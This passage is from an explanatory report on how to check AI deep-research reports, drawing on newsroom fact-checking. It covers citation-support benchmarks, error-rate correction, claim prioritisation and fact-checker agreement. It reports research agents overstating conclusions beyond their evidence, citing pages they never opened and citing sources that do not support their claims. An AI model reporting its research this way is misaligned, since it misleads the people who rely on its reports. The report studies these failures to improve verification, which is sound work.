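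The researchers got a much better result by running a rule-based program first and passing only the uncertain references to a model. This combination caught 99.0 percent of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of the real ones. But they had developed the program alongside the test, so they treat the result as an upper limit. They also found that the ranking of tools depends on whether a real paper with the wrong conference name counts as a hallucination, and conferences haven't agreed on that.

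### Whether the source supports the claim

Onweller and colleagues studied citations in reports by 14 models with web search. They drew on 130 research questions and scored each pair of claim and citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts. The results for seven of the models were:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
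|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and finds pages on the right topic still knows little about whether those pages contain the cited facts. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, so newer models weren't always better.

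The last column probably makes the reports look somewhat worse than they were. The program checks each citation separately, so both citations in the cycling sentence would fail. It also assigns each citation to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been intended to cover. The comparison may also rest on fewer than 130 questions per model, because the share of questions on which each model produced a usable report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, which doesn't fit a sample of 130.

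In a second experiment, the researchers varied how many times two models could use their tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 78.6 to 16.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 percent for Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent. The researchers suspect that the models had too much material to combine accurately. Another possible explanation is that longer searches lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

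Jeong's audit found a much lower rate, with 15.9 percent of real citations failing to support their claim. But it accepted partial support and used different models and questions, so the two results don't contradict each other. The rate also depended on which model judged the citations, and fell to 10.6 percent when Opus 4.7 replaced GLM-5.1. In a preliminary check, people who weren't medical experts flagged fewer still, and they agreed with the software less often than the two models agreed with each other.

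*DEER* compares whole systems on 50 report-writing tasks that experts adapted from difficult exam questions. It scores the integrity of outside information out of 10. Models without web search scored between 1.1 and 2.3, and those with search or a full deep research system scored between 5.1 and 7.0. OpenAI's deep research system scored highest, at 6.97. The score combines several measures, so this doesn't mean that sources supported 69.7 percent of its claims. Models that could reason but not search generally scored higher than those with search on the analysis and structure of their reports.

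### Claims that go further than the evidence

A source can support a claim even when the rest of the evidence calls for a weaker claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. In one of its examples, a report concluded that one way of building image models looked more promising than another. A judge looking only for support would have passed this claim, because a paper cited in the report reported that the favoured approach won when people compared the images. But a table in the same paper showed that approach losing on an automatic test.

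The researchers use two agents to detect smoothing. One searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports a conclusion, and the other searches the same documents for anything that limits or contradicts it. The program groups the evidence by topic, and a judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (a fundamentally misleading claim). A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing.

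They tested seven systems, including newer models than those in Onweller and colleagues' study. On 65 questions about AI research, material smoothing appeared in 27 percent of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6, 29 percent from GPT Luna 5.6, 52 percent from Claude Opus 5.5, 60 percent from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 percent from Gemini Deep Research. These shares cover only each report's main conclusions, about seven per report. They may also be too high, because when a human annotator scored a sample of 73 claims, only 62 percent of those the judge had scored 3 or above also got 3 or above from the annotator.

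The agents often cited pages they had not read. Luna opened 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. For the rest, they relied on the short excerpts in search results, which can easily leave out a study's limitations.

The researchers then gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Material smoothing fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. The documents or the instructions alone helped much less. This suggests a system could prevent many of these errors by reading its sources before it writes, leaving fewer for a checker to find.

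### Whether the source is reliable and the claim true

The reliability of the cited sources gets less attention. *DEER* measures how reliable a report's references are, but the three checks in *Cited but Not Verified* don't, so a claim copied accurately from an unreliable website would pass all three.

A program has to look beyond the report's own citations to test whether a claim is true. Huang and colleagues built one that reads the whole report for context, searches for other documents and summarises them. It then searches each document for answers to follow-up questions, because a summary may omit a decisive detail. If the evidence is still insufficient, it looks for more documents.

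On 621 claims from AI research reports, the program agreed with the expert-audited verdicts 83.4 percent of the time when it ran on GPT-4.1 and 87.2 percent when it ran on GPT-5. Four older fact-checking programs, which mostly compare a claim with short search excerpts, agreed between 52.5 and 58.5 percent of the time. They often called a claim unsupported when their search had failed to find the evidence. Excluding the errors the researchers had planted, 27 percent of the claims were unsupported.

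This kind of check costs more. The GPT-4.1 version cost about $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3 percent. A complete *DEER* evaluation costs between $0.50 and $1 per report, but its factual check compares claims only with the report's own sources.

### Correcting for the checker's own mistakes

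An error rate from an automatic checker includes the checker's own mistakes. Readers can estimate how many claims are actually faulty if they also know the checker's sensitivity (the share of faulty claims it flags) and specificity (the share of sound claims it passes).

The flagged claims come from two groups, the faulty claims that the checker catches and the sound ones that it flags by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship, which for faulty claims is:

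> flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

> true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20 percent of claims. The true share of faulty claims is then (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 14 percent. Out of 1,000 claims, about 143 would be faulty. The checker would flag 114 of those, miss 29, and wrongly flag 86 of the 857 sound claims, so about 43 percent of its 200 flags would be false alarms.

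*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate can be too high or too low. With the values above, it is too high when fewer than a third of the claims are faulty and too low when more than a third are. If the checker flagged fewer than 10 percent of claims, the formula would give a negative number, which would indicate chance variation in a small sample or a wrong value for sensitivity or specificity.

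The values in the example are realistic for a good checker. Huang and colleagues' program, running on GPT-4.1, passed 88 percent of the supported claims, and its other published scores imply that it caught about three-quarters of the unsupported ones. The correction works less well for a weak checker because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. VeriScore, an older program in the same test, passed only 37 percent of the supported claims, which puts the denominator at about 0.15. An error of one percentage point in the flagged rate would then move the corrected rate by six or seven points.

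Someone also has to label a sample of claims by hand to measure sensitivity and specificity. If people labelled 100 faulty and 100 sound claims for the checker in the example, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 21 percent for the true rate. Running the checker on more claims wouldn't narrow the interval much. The labelled claims should resemble those in the reports under review, because a checker that is good at spotting wrong dates may be poor at spotting overstated conclusions.

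The same formula shows how much the result for GPT-5.4 in *Cited but Not Verified* depends on the judge, which failed 52.3 percent of that model's citations. If the judge caught 90 percent of the bad citations and passed 80 percent of the good ones, the true failure rate would be about 46 percent. If it caught the same share of bad citations but passed only 60 percent of the good ones, the true rate would be about 25 percent. Either rate would justify checking the report, but the higher one would mean nearly twice as many citations to correct.

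### What a human checker adds

Software is much better than people at covering a whole report. A program can check every claim it extracts from a long report for a few dollars or less, and repeat this after each revision. It also avoids the main weakness of the newspaper model, which is that people skip sentences that sound plausible.

But the program can only check claims against sources it can open. In the invented magazine feature about street lights, the council's press release supports the claim that the town replaced its lamps in 2019, and the engineer's interview supports the claim that the lighting bill halved, so a program limited to the source file would pass both. If the newspaper article had also described the moth study as showing a decline, the program would pass the feature's most damaging error. It would probably catch only "experts agree", since the file includes only one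 expert.

A program that could search the web might find the council's accounts and Reyes's study. But search alone wouldn't let it do everything the magazine's checker did, such as phoning Reyes to ask whether the quotation was fair. An agent could in principle send an email or place a call, but none of the programs described here does. These programs also start from the claims in the report, so they have no direct way to notice that an important study is missing. The agent that Singha Roy and colleagues use to look for contrary evidence searches only the documents the report already cites.

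People can make good use of a program's verdicts when they come with evidence. In Huang and colleagues' study, the specialists judged 60.8 percent of the hidden test claims correctly on their own, and 90.9 percent after three rounds of reviewing verdicts from increasingly strong checkers. They saw the same claims in each round, so familiarity may explain some of the gain. In 22.4 percent of their decisions, they corrected a mistake of their own after seeing a correct verdict, and in 2.8 percent a wrong verdict misled them. In another 11.2 percent, the specialist and the program were both wrong and the error remained.

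## Editors: choosing what to check and deciding what is published

Once claims have been flagged, someone has to choose which ones are worth the hours it takes to resolve them, and someone has to decide whether the text is fit to use. In newsrooms, editors make both decisions, though often they are different editors working at opposite ends of the process.

### Choosing which claims to check

A news desk editor at a fact-checking organisation hears more pitches than the team can handle. The editors who spoke to Juneja and Mitra looked first at how prominent the speaker was and how much attention the claim was getting online. They also asked how many people were likely to believe it and what harm might follow. One interviewee described stages of harm, from physical injury to loss of social standing, and said the most harmful claims were checked first. The editors turned down opinions and anything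 that records couldn't settle, as well as false claims that hardly anyone had seen, because a published fact-check would give those claims a bigger audience.

*Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews in late 2021 with eight people at the British organisation Full Fact and at a large British news organisation. Both teams chose which claims to check in a discussion at the start of the day. One news editor named spread, severity and amplification as the three tests for choosing a claim.

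In two of their cases, the claim with the larger audience had the lower potential for harm. A presenter said on national television that 90 percent of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated. The fact-checker knew from a recent article that the real figure was about 36 percent. The claim reached many people and had come up many times, but its potential for harm was fairly low because the presenter was urging people to get vaccinated, which was sound advice. In the other case, a well-known author wrote in a weekly magazine that vaccines couldn't stop the virus from spreading. Fewer people would see this claim, but the author had built a careful argument from data, and readers who believed it could come to serious harm. The fact-checker also had to work out what the sentence meant. It was true if it meant that vaccines don't prevent every infection, but in context it read as a claim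 that they make no difference to the spread, which was false.

Editors may later take up a claim they first passed over. The news organisation's team had worked on a piece about the drug ivermectin for months, but it met the threshold only when people started rushing to buy the drug.

Someone reviewing an AI report with 200 claims has the same shortage of time and can use most of these criteria. Reach becomes the number of people or decisions that will depend on the claim, and harm means the same thing as before. Checkability still matters, but uncheckable claims need different handling. A fact-checking organisation can leave them alone because somebody else made them, whereas whoever publishes an AI report has to cut them or tell readers that nobody could confirm them. Amplification is mostly not a concern, since checking an unpublished sentence doesn't spread it.

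The editors said much less about the chance that a claim is wrong. They hardly need to, because fact-checkers pitch claims that already look dubious. Most claims in an AI report may well be right, so the reader also has to estimate how likely each one is to be wrong.

### A rule for ranking claims

Editors weigh these things in conversation. Turned into arithmetic, the choice looks like this:

> priority = chance of error × cost of error ÷ checking time

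Multiplying the first two terms gives the expected loss from leaving a claim unchecked. Dividing that by the time gives the loss avoided per minute of work, assuming the check finds the error.

Suppose a school district asks a deep research system whether to buy air purifiers for its 300 classrooms. The district, the report and the figures are all invented:

| Claim in the report | Chance of error | Cost if wrong | Minutes to check | Priority (dollars per minute) |
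|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each purifier costs $40 a year to run | 20% | $30,000 | 5 | 1,200 |
| Purifiers cut pupil absence by a fifth | 30% | $200,000 | 60 | 1,000 |
| No district using this model has had complaints about noise | 40% | $20,000 | 240 | 33 |
| The district's classrooms have twice the recommended level of fine dust | 10% | $500 | 10 | 5 |

The running cost comes first because checking it against a data sheet takes five minutes and could save an expected $6,000. The absence claim carries the largest expected loss, $60,000, but comes second because checking it means spending an hour reading the trial behind it. The noise claim is the most likely to be wrong, but it comes third because confirming that something never happened means phoning one district after another.

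Following the list from the top can be a mistake when time is very short. A reader with exactly one hour who checks the running cost first has 55 minutes left, which isn't enough to check the absence claim. Spending the whole hour on the absence claim would avoid ten times as much expected loss. It is safer to compare the sets of checks that fit in the time available.

The $500 in the last row is too low because it covers only correcting one sentence and sending the report out again. If the air in the classrooms is already clean, the district has little reason to buy purifiers, and the other three claims no longer matter. Counting the wasted $200,000 as the cost of this error raises the claim's priority from 5 to 2,000 dollars a minute and moves it from last place to first. The cost of an error therefore has to include the effect on everything that depends on the claim. Magazine checkers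 do this less formally when they read a whole story for the claims it depends on before they check any single line.

The chance of error is the hardest number to estimate. Readers who guess will probably underestimate it for precise, confident sentences, and will then skip the same plausible errors that newspaper editors miss. Measured error rates are a better starting point. Singha Roy and colleagues found that main conclusions often went further than the evidence, so readers should probably assign a higher chance of error to a conclusion than to a date. Readers can also spend some of their time checking randomly chosen claims, which would show how often claims that seem safe are wrong.

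The estimates should change as claims are checked. If the trial turns out not to contain the absence figure, every other claim that cites the trial becomes more doubtful. Even with good estimates, ranking the sentences in a report won't reveal a study that the report left out.

### Sending a fact-check back

Copy editors review the article after the fact-checker has written it and given a verdict. According to Juneja and Mitra, the article goes through two or three rounds, each with a different copy editor. The first round focuses on the central premise. One copy editor reads the piece three times before changing anything, looking for the original claim and the case against it, and asks, "Does it really hold?" If there are doubts, the article goes back to the news desk, and the fact-checker has to resolve them. Copy editors also check whether the fact-checker has interpreted the original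 statement correctly, used several primary sources and supplied working links.

A citation-checking program compares one sentence with one source, while the copy editor asks whether all the evidence together supports the verdict. The school report could pass every citation check and still fail the copy editor's review. For example, if the absence trial took place in a city full of wildfire smoke, the report might describe the trial accurately but recommend purifiers for a district with ordinary air.

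The second round of editing is for language and flow, and the third is for making the piece more interesting to read. Three rounds may therefore include only one check of the evidence, followed by rewriting that can change the claims. For example, a copy editor might shorten "no good evidence that the drug works" to "the drug doesn't work" after the evidence check is finished. One organisation's project board had a column for quality control and final review between the last copy edit and publication. That would be a sensible place to compare the final wording with the evidence again.

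### The power to stop publication

A review removes an error only if someone finds it and then corrects the text, so the share of errors removed is the share found multiplied by the share of those that are corrected. If a checker finds 80 percent of the errors and the writer fixes half of those, the review removes 40 percent. Using a checker who finds 90 percent would raise that to only 45 percent. Keeping the first checker and having the writer fix 90 percent of the errors found would raise it to 72 percent.

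Writers are more likely to act on some corrections than others. Changing a date takes a second, but accepting that the main finding is wrong may mean throwing away weeks of work, and the person who did that work is badly placed to make the decision. A checker who can only give advice will usually persuade the writer to change the date, but may not persuade them that the finding is wrong. An editor who can hold the story can make the writer answer the objection before publication, but only if every story has to go through the editor.

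Deep research systems tend to have nobody in the editor's position, since either the orchestrator revises its own report or the editing agents leave the research unchanged. The decision is left to the person who asked for the report, who can refuse to forward it, cite it or act on it. But that person may be in a hurry and may have no list of objections.

Developers could give part of the veto to software, so that a report with an unsupported claim never reaches the reader, but false alarms limit how far this can go. If a checker wrongly flags 10 percent of sound claims, and the false alarms are independent, a report with 50 sound claims has about a 0.5 percent chance of no flags (0.9 to the power of 50), so nearly every good report of that length would be blocked. If only the five claims that the conclusion depends on could block the report, its chance of passing would be about 59 percent,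 and a person could check the rest. An automatic veto therefore needs an editor's judgement about which claims are important enough to block a report.

### Who can check most cheaply

Some Norwegian newsrooms already use a model to check AI suggestions before people review them. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how VG, the country's largest newspaper, has one model suggest a headline, search terms and other details for each of roughly 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. Across all newsrooms using the system, it rejected roughly one in six suggestions in October 2026. The journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too, so the people responsible for the story review them last.

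The rejection rate shows that the second model can block some suggestions, a job the journalists would otherwise have to do themselves. By itself, the rate doesn't show how many of the rejected suggestions were bad, or how many bad ones got through.

Trattner wanted to know what the human part costs. At *Bergens Tidende*, a regional daily, AI isn't allowed to write the reporters' own stories, but it does write a short version of each finished one. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimated the times:

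| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| The reporter checks the AI's short version | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| An editor looks at it as well | Another minute or two |
| The reporter writes a short version by hand | Three to five minutes |

Vold guesses that about one in ten short versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing. At their slowest, the two checks together take about four minutes, as long as writing a short version by hand, although an editor would presumably look at a handwritten version too.

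Trattner says checking takes little time because the reporter already knows the story. Office workers seem to fare worse. In one survey Trattner cites, of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, rework took up nearly 40 percent of the time AI had saved. In another, of 1,150 American employees, each piece of polished but useless AI work took nearly two hours to deal with. Office workers often check work they didn't do themselves, so they first have to find out what a right answer would look like.

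These are estimates and survey answers about quite different kinds of text, and nobody timed the work. Trattner also discloses ties to the newsrooms. Schibsted Media, which owns both papers, and *Bergens Tidende* are partners in the research centre Trattner directs and help fund it. Trattner is also preparing a grant application with the third news organisation in the article, the small local paper *Fjell-Ljom*.

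Even so, the explanation is plausible, and it is bad news for readers of AI research reports. The reporter at *Bergens Tidende* did the reporting but didn't write the summary, and so has a rare combination of close knowledge of the material and some distance from the text. Nobody has both with a deep research report. The agents that read the sources have the material at hand, but they would probably repeat their own misreadings. The person who asked for the report has the distance but not the knowledge. A specialist in the subject comes closest, but the specialists whom Huang and colleagues tested misjudged many of the hidden claims even in their own fields, so knowing a field is evidently no substitute for having done the particular research.

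### Whether models can judge research

If catching up with the material takes people so much effort, it would be useful to let a model make some of the editorial decisions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to a news desk editor's choice between pitches. They used a model to write proposals for AI safety research, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred.

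The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. The others scored as low as about 41 percent, and none of them did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance at 77 percent by comparing each preference with scores from researchers who had rated the same proposals but hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The two proposals in a pair often had different raters, so this figure is partly simulated. A stricter comparison, using only researchers who had scored both proposals, gave 83 percent but covered just 50 pairs.

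Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 percent.

The human figure of 77 percent also needs care, because it applies to clear cases. On ordinary pairs, before any discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Recordings of the discussions show that in 17 percent of the disagreements someone had misread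 the proposal, which a second reading would fix. More careful reading wouldn't settle the 23 percent in which the researchers had different expectations about how the science would turn out, or the 21 percent in which they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

Readers of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had been able to discuss their judgements and the models had not. The reply conceded that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is not long to form a considered opinion.

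The benchmark is also small, with 92 pairs drawn from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, guessing would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance.

Results from other tasks are at least partly more favourable. According to analyses of AI research that Hall and Myers (2026) mention in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, models' ability to direct their own work has doubled every three months since December 2025 and has passed a baseline set by human experts. But Hall and Myers point out that AI research is a much cleaner field than politics, and they wanted to know how models would do in a messier one.

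Hall and Myers asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals blind with condensed papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser, judging the research design and the importance of the question separately. The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 percent of the time, but almost all the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models released since January 2026 beat him on design. Most still lost on importance. However, the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were important, so it isn't clear what the models were failing to match.

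The models in *IdeaTaste* (2026) were better at finding the directions that a field was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. This is nearly the reverse of the previous study, which suggests that models are good at method and poor at choosing topics. *IdeaTaste* compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computing with what human researchers went on to publish. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, marked the AI ones down most on their chances of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than overlooked ones. The two studies cover different fields and use different measures, and either difference could explain the conflict.

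Choosing a measure has been a problem in this research from early on. *TastyBench*, an earlier and more tentative test, had models predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but the researchers suspected that citation speed was a poor measure of good taste.

All of these tests are about choosing or designing research. Deciding which claims in a finished report most need checking is a narrower task with a more definite answer, because one can suppose a claim is false and see whether the conclusion still holds. A direct test would have specialists do this for every claim in a set of reports, then ask models and human editors to pick the ten claims they would check first. It should also measure how much the editors agree with one another, since the researchers in TASTE agreed so little before they talked.

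## Outside fact-checkers and investigators

External fact-checkers aren't given a draft to check, so they spend much of their time watching speeches, news sites and social media for statements that sound wrong. Juneja and Mitra call this monitoring one of the most tedious steps. Fact-checkers plan some of it around elections and big speeches, and otherwise follow whatever people are discussing that day. They keep lists of accounts that have spread false claims before. Readers send tips, which help most with private WhatsApp groups that outsiders can't search. Part-time local reporters pass on rumours in regional languages.

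### From a suspicious post to a verdict

A post may contain several claims, so the fact-checker first decides which to check. For their partnership with Facebook, the fact-checkers in the study picked one claim per article, partly to avoid confusing readers. Longer fact-checks covered several claims. The fact-checker's pitch to the news desk editor explains why the claim needs checking and how they expect to get the evidence. This lets the editor turn down a claim that no available record would settle, before anyone spends a day on it.

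Once the editor agrees, the fact-checker saves a copy of the post in a web archive. People often delete a false claim after a fact-check appears, and without the copy nobody could show that it had existed. Readers of an AI report also have reason to save it, along with the pages it cites, because asking the system the same question again may produce a different report.

Fact-checkers then look for who first shared the claim and in what context. One interviewee's team starts with the comments under a post. A commenter on one video had pointed out that it was incomplete and linked to the full recording, which showed the team what had really happened.

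The fact-checker then gathers several sources. The interviewees used government databases, peer-reviewed papers and statements from experts such as doctors and meteorologists. They also counted mainstream news reports as authoritative, although a news report is usually someone's account of a primary source. *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), requires organisations that sign the code to use primary sources wherever suitable ones are available and to check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant.

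The verdict is usually a label, but there is no common scale. PolitiFact has six labels, from "true" down to "pants on fire", while *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column awarded one to four Pinocchios. If the claim is false, the fact-checker asks whoever made it for a correction. The published article links to the claim and to all the sources so that readers can repeat the check. Signatories of the code must also present relevant evidence that seems to support the claim, as well as evidence against it. Many of the AI reports that Singha Roy and colleagues tested would have failed that requirement because their conclusions left out contrary evidence from the documents they cited.

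### What independence buys and what it costs

An external fact-checker has no stake in the story. They didn't choose its sources, won't lose weeks of work if its main finding turns out to be wrong, and can publish a verdict the author dislikes. In-house checkers depend on the editorial staff to accept their corrections. Insiders can sometimes be independent too, as when a fellow reporter exposed Claas Relotius's fabrications.

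The main drawback is that an outsider has no source file. Suppose the magazine had printed its feature about Ostley's street lights without checking it. An outside fact-checker would probably choose the claim about moths, because other towns might act on it. They could read Ana Reyes's study, see that it compared two kinds of lamp, and phone Reyes to confirm this. But they wouldn't have the interview recording or the engineer's notes, and they couldn't tell whether the writer had misread the study or had only read a newspaper article about it. They could ask the writer, and signatories to the IFCN code should seek evidence from the person who made a claim where possible. If the writer doesn't answer in time, they go ahead without a reply.

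Outside fact-checkers can start only after publication, so another town may cancel its order for new lamps before they find an error. Even then, a correction may not reach everyone who read the original.

Outsiders also choose which claims to check, and they mostly choose ones that already look false. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* that only 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of Snopes's rated a claim true or mostly true. Those percentages are a poor measure of how often public figures tell the truth. Similarly, a reader who checks only the strange-looking sentences in an AI report can't use the results to estimate the report's overall error rate.

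### How often fact-checkers agree

Knowing how often two competent fact-checkers reach the same verdict is useful before asking for a second outside opinion. Researchers have given answers from "not often enough" to "almost always", largely because they measured agreement differently.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements with labels such as "half true". The abstract of an earlier version, posted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which Lim considered much too low by social science standards.

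Kappa measures agreement after allowing for luck:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Correcting for chance makes a big difference in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, which had three professional fact-checkers rate the same articles. All three chose the same rating for 49.3 percent of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0 percent, and all three differed on the rest. An average pair therefore agreed on 49.3 + (42.0 ÷ 3) = 63.3 percent. The researchers reported a kappa of 0.38, using a version for more than two raters, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 41 percent.

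Lee, Xiong and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They collected 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact had published up to August 2022 and used software to find claims that both had checked. There were 749, or about 6.5 percent of the total for either organisation. The ratings were identical for 521 of these and different for 228. The researchers then read the 228 by hand to find out why:

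| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| The organisations use different scales | 98 |
| They focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One published before the evidence was available | 13 |
| They contradicted each other | 1 |

The only contradiction concerned a 2014 column by the politician Ben Carson, which proposed deporting "anyone" caught in voter fraud. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim about the column mostly true. PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated the claim mostly false.

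The finding of only one conflict in 749 pairs depends on what the researchers excused. The 57 pairs that weren't the same claim don't belong in the comparison, and without them the ratings matched in 521 of 692 cases, or 75 percent. The 59 differences of focus are harder to dismiss. In one, Snopes rated false a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 percent pay rise, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because the budget for their offices had gone up. The two organisations agreed on the facts but differed over how much credit the claim deserved, so whether they disagreed depends on whether one cares about the facts or the label.

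The verdicts weren't always independent either. Snopes rated a claim about the rapper DMX and the COVID-19 vaccine "unproven." Three days later, PolitiFact rated it "false" in an article that cited Snopes. Fact-checkers who read one another's work may agree more often than they would if they worked separately.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared how the *Post* and PolitiFact rated statements Donald Trump made during his first term as president. The *Post* had tried to log every false or misleading statement, and its database of 30,573 included 77.4 percent of the 513 that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. Where the researchers could compare severity ratings, the correlation was only moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, only one appeared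 in the *Post*'s database. The researchers concluded that fact-checkers almost always agree on whether a statement is true, and differ mainly over what to check and how severely to judge it.

That conclusion may be too generous, because the *Post*'s database left out statements that its staff judged true. If PolitiFact called a statement false and the *Post* judged it true, the statement would be missing from the database, and the researchers would count it as one that the *Post* had not selected. Some of the missing 22.6 percent could be such disagreements. The researchers also searched Snopes and FactCheck.org for the statements in 100 random PolitiFact fact-checks. They found no disagreements over truth, but Snopes had checked only eight of the statements and FactCheck.org, which usually drops a claim that appears to be true, had checked 21.

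Fact-checkers have long argued over whether to use ratings. While discussing Lim's work, Poynter (2017) pointed out that choosing a rating is an editorial method, not a scientific one, and that readers may look only at the rating. Bill Adair, who created PolitiFact's scale, defended ratings but admitted they aren't perfect.

Two people reviewing an AI report will probably agree more often on whether a source contradicts a claim than on whether it supports the claim "mostly" or "partly". A reviewer should therefore pass on the evidence and the reason for the verdict, so that the next person can tell a factual dispute from a difference over labels.

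### Who checks the fact-checkers

When an organisation applies for IFCN's badge, an independent assessor checks its work against 31 criteria, and an advisory board reviews the assessment for fairness and consistency. Applicants must apply the same standard to equivalent claims no matter who made them, name any funder that supplies at least 5 percent of their income, and correct their mistakes openly. Most of the criteria concern how an organisation works, so the badge doesn't guarantee that a particular verdict is right.

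The assessors' experience varies, and IFCN's *Meet our external assessors* lists one person who had assessed 37 applications and another who had assessed three. Gehrke and Heinrich (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers*, interviewed 16 assessors and advisory board members from IFCN and its European counterpart, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. They found that evaluations were not always uniform, despite the written codes, and that assessors sometimes faced what they call a "neutrality dilemma".

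Assessors' own neutrality has also caused disputes. The Dispatch's *Is a Trump Critic 'In Charge'* describes the criticism of an assessor who had made partisan remarks. The Dispatch disclosed that the same assessor had reviewed its own fact-checking team. Sky News had to correct an article that said this assessor was in charge of appointing fact-checkers, because the assessor makes a recommendation and a board decides. Having a board decide limits one assessor's influence if its members examine the work themselves and don't just approve the recommendation.

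Gehrke and Heinrich's interviewees also worried that fact-checkers were becoming dependent on technology companies. IFCN's own survey, *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), partly supports this concern. It covers 141 organisations in 71 countries, and 57 percent of those that answered relied on a single source for at least half of their income. Meta's programme supplied an average of 34 percent of revenue, down from 45.5 percent a year earlier. Fact-checkers that are independent of politicians can therefore still need money from a company whose platform carries the false claims they check.

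The field has also become poorer. Only 22.6 percent of organisations described their finances as sustainable, and 38.3 percent had cut full-time staff during 2025. Nearly 62 percent had ten or fewer full-time employees. Coverage narrowed in every subject on the questionnaire, and the share of organisations checking claims about climate science fell from 75.2 to 55.5 percent. Even so, 62 percent said their audience had grown.

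*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) lists 437 active fact-checking projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab as of June 1, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The decline is modest so far, and there are still more than twice as many projects as at the end of 2016. The *Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, so one of the two organisations in Lim's comparison no longer offers a second opinion.

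More than half of the organisations in the IFCN survey had adopted AI tools, most commonly for research. This could weaken an outside check on an AI-generated report. If the fact-checker's AI tool searches the same pages as the system that wrote the report, both may miss the same contrary evidence.

### Tracing a falsehood that keeps coming back

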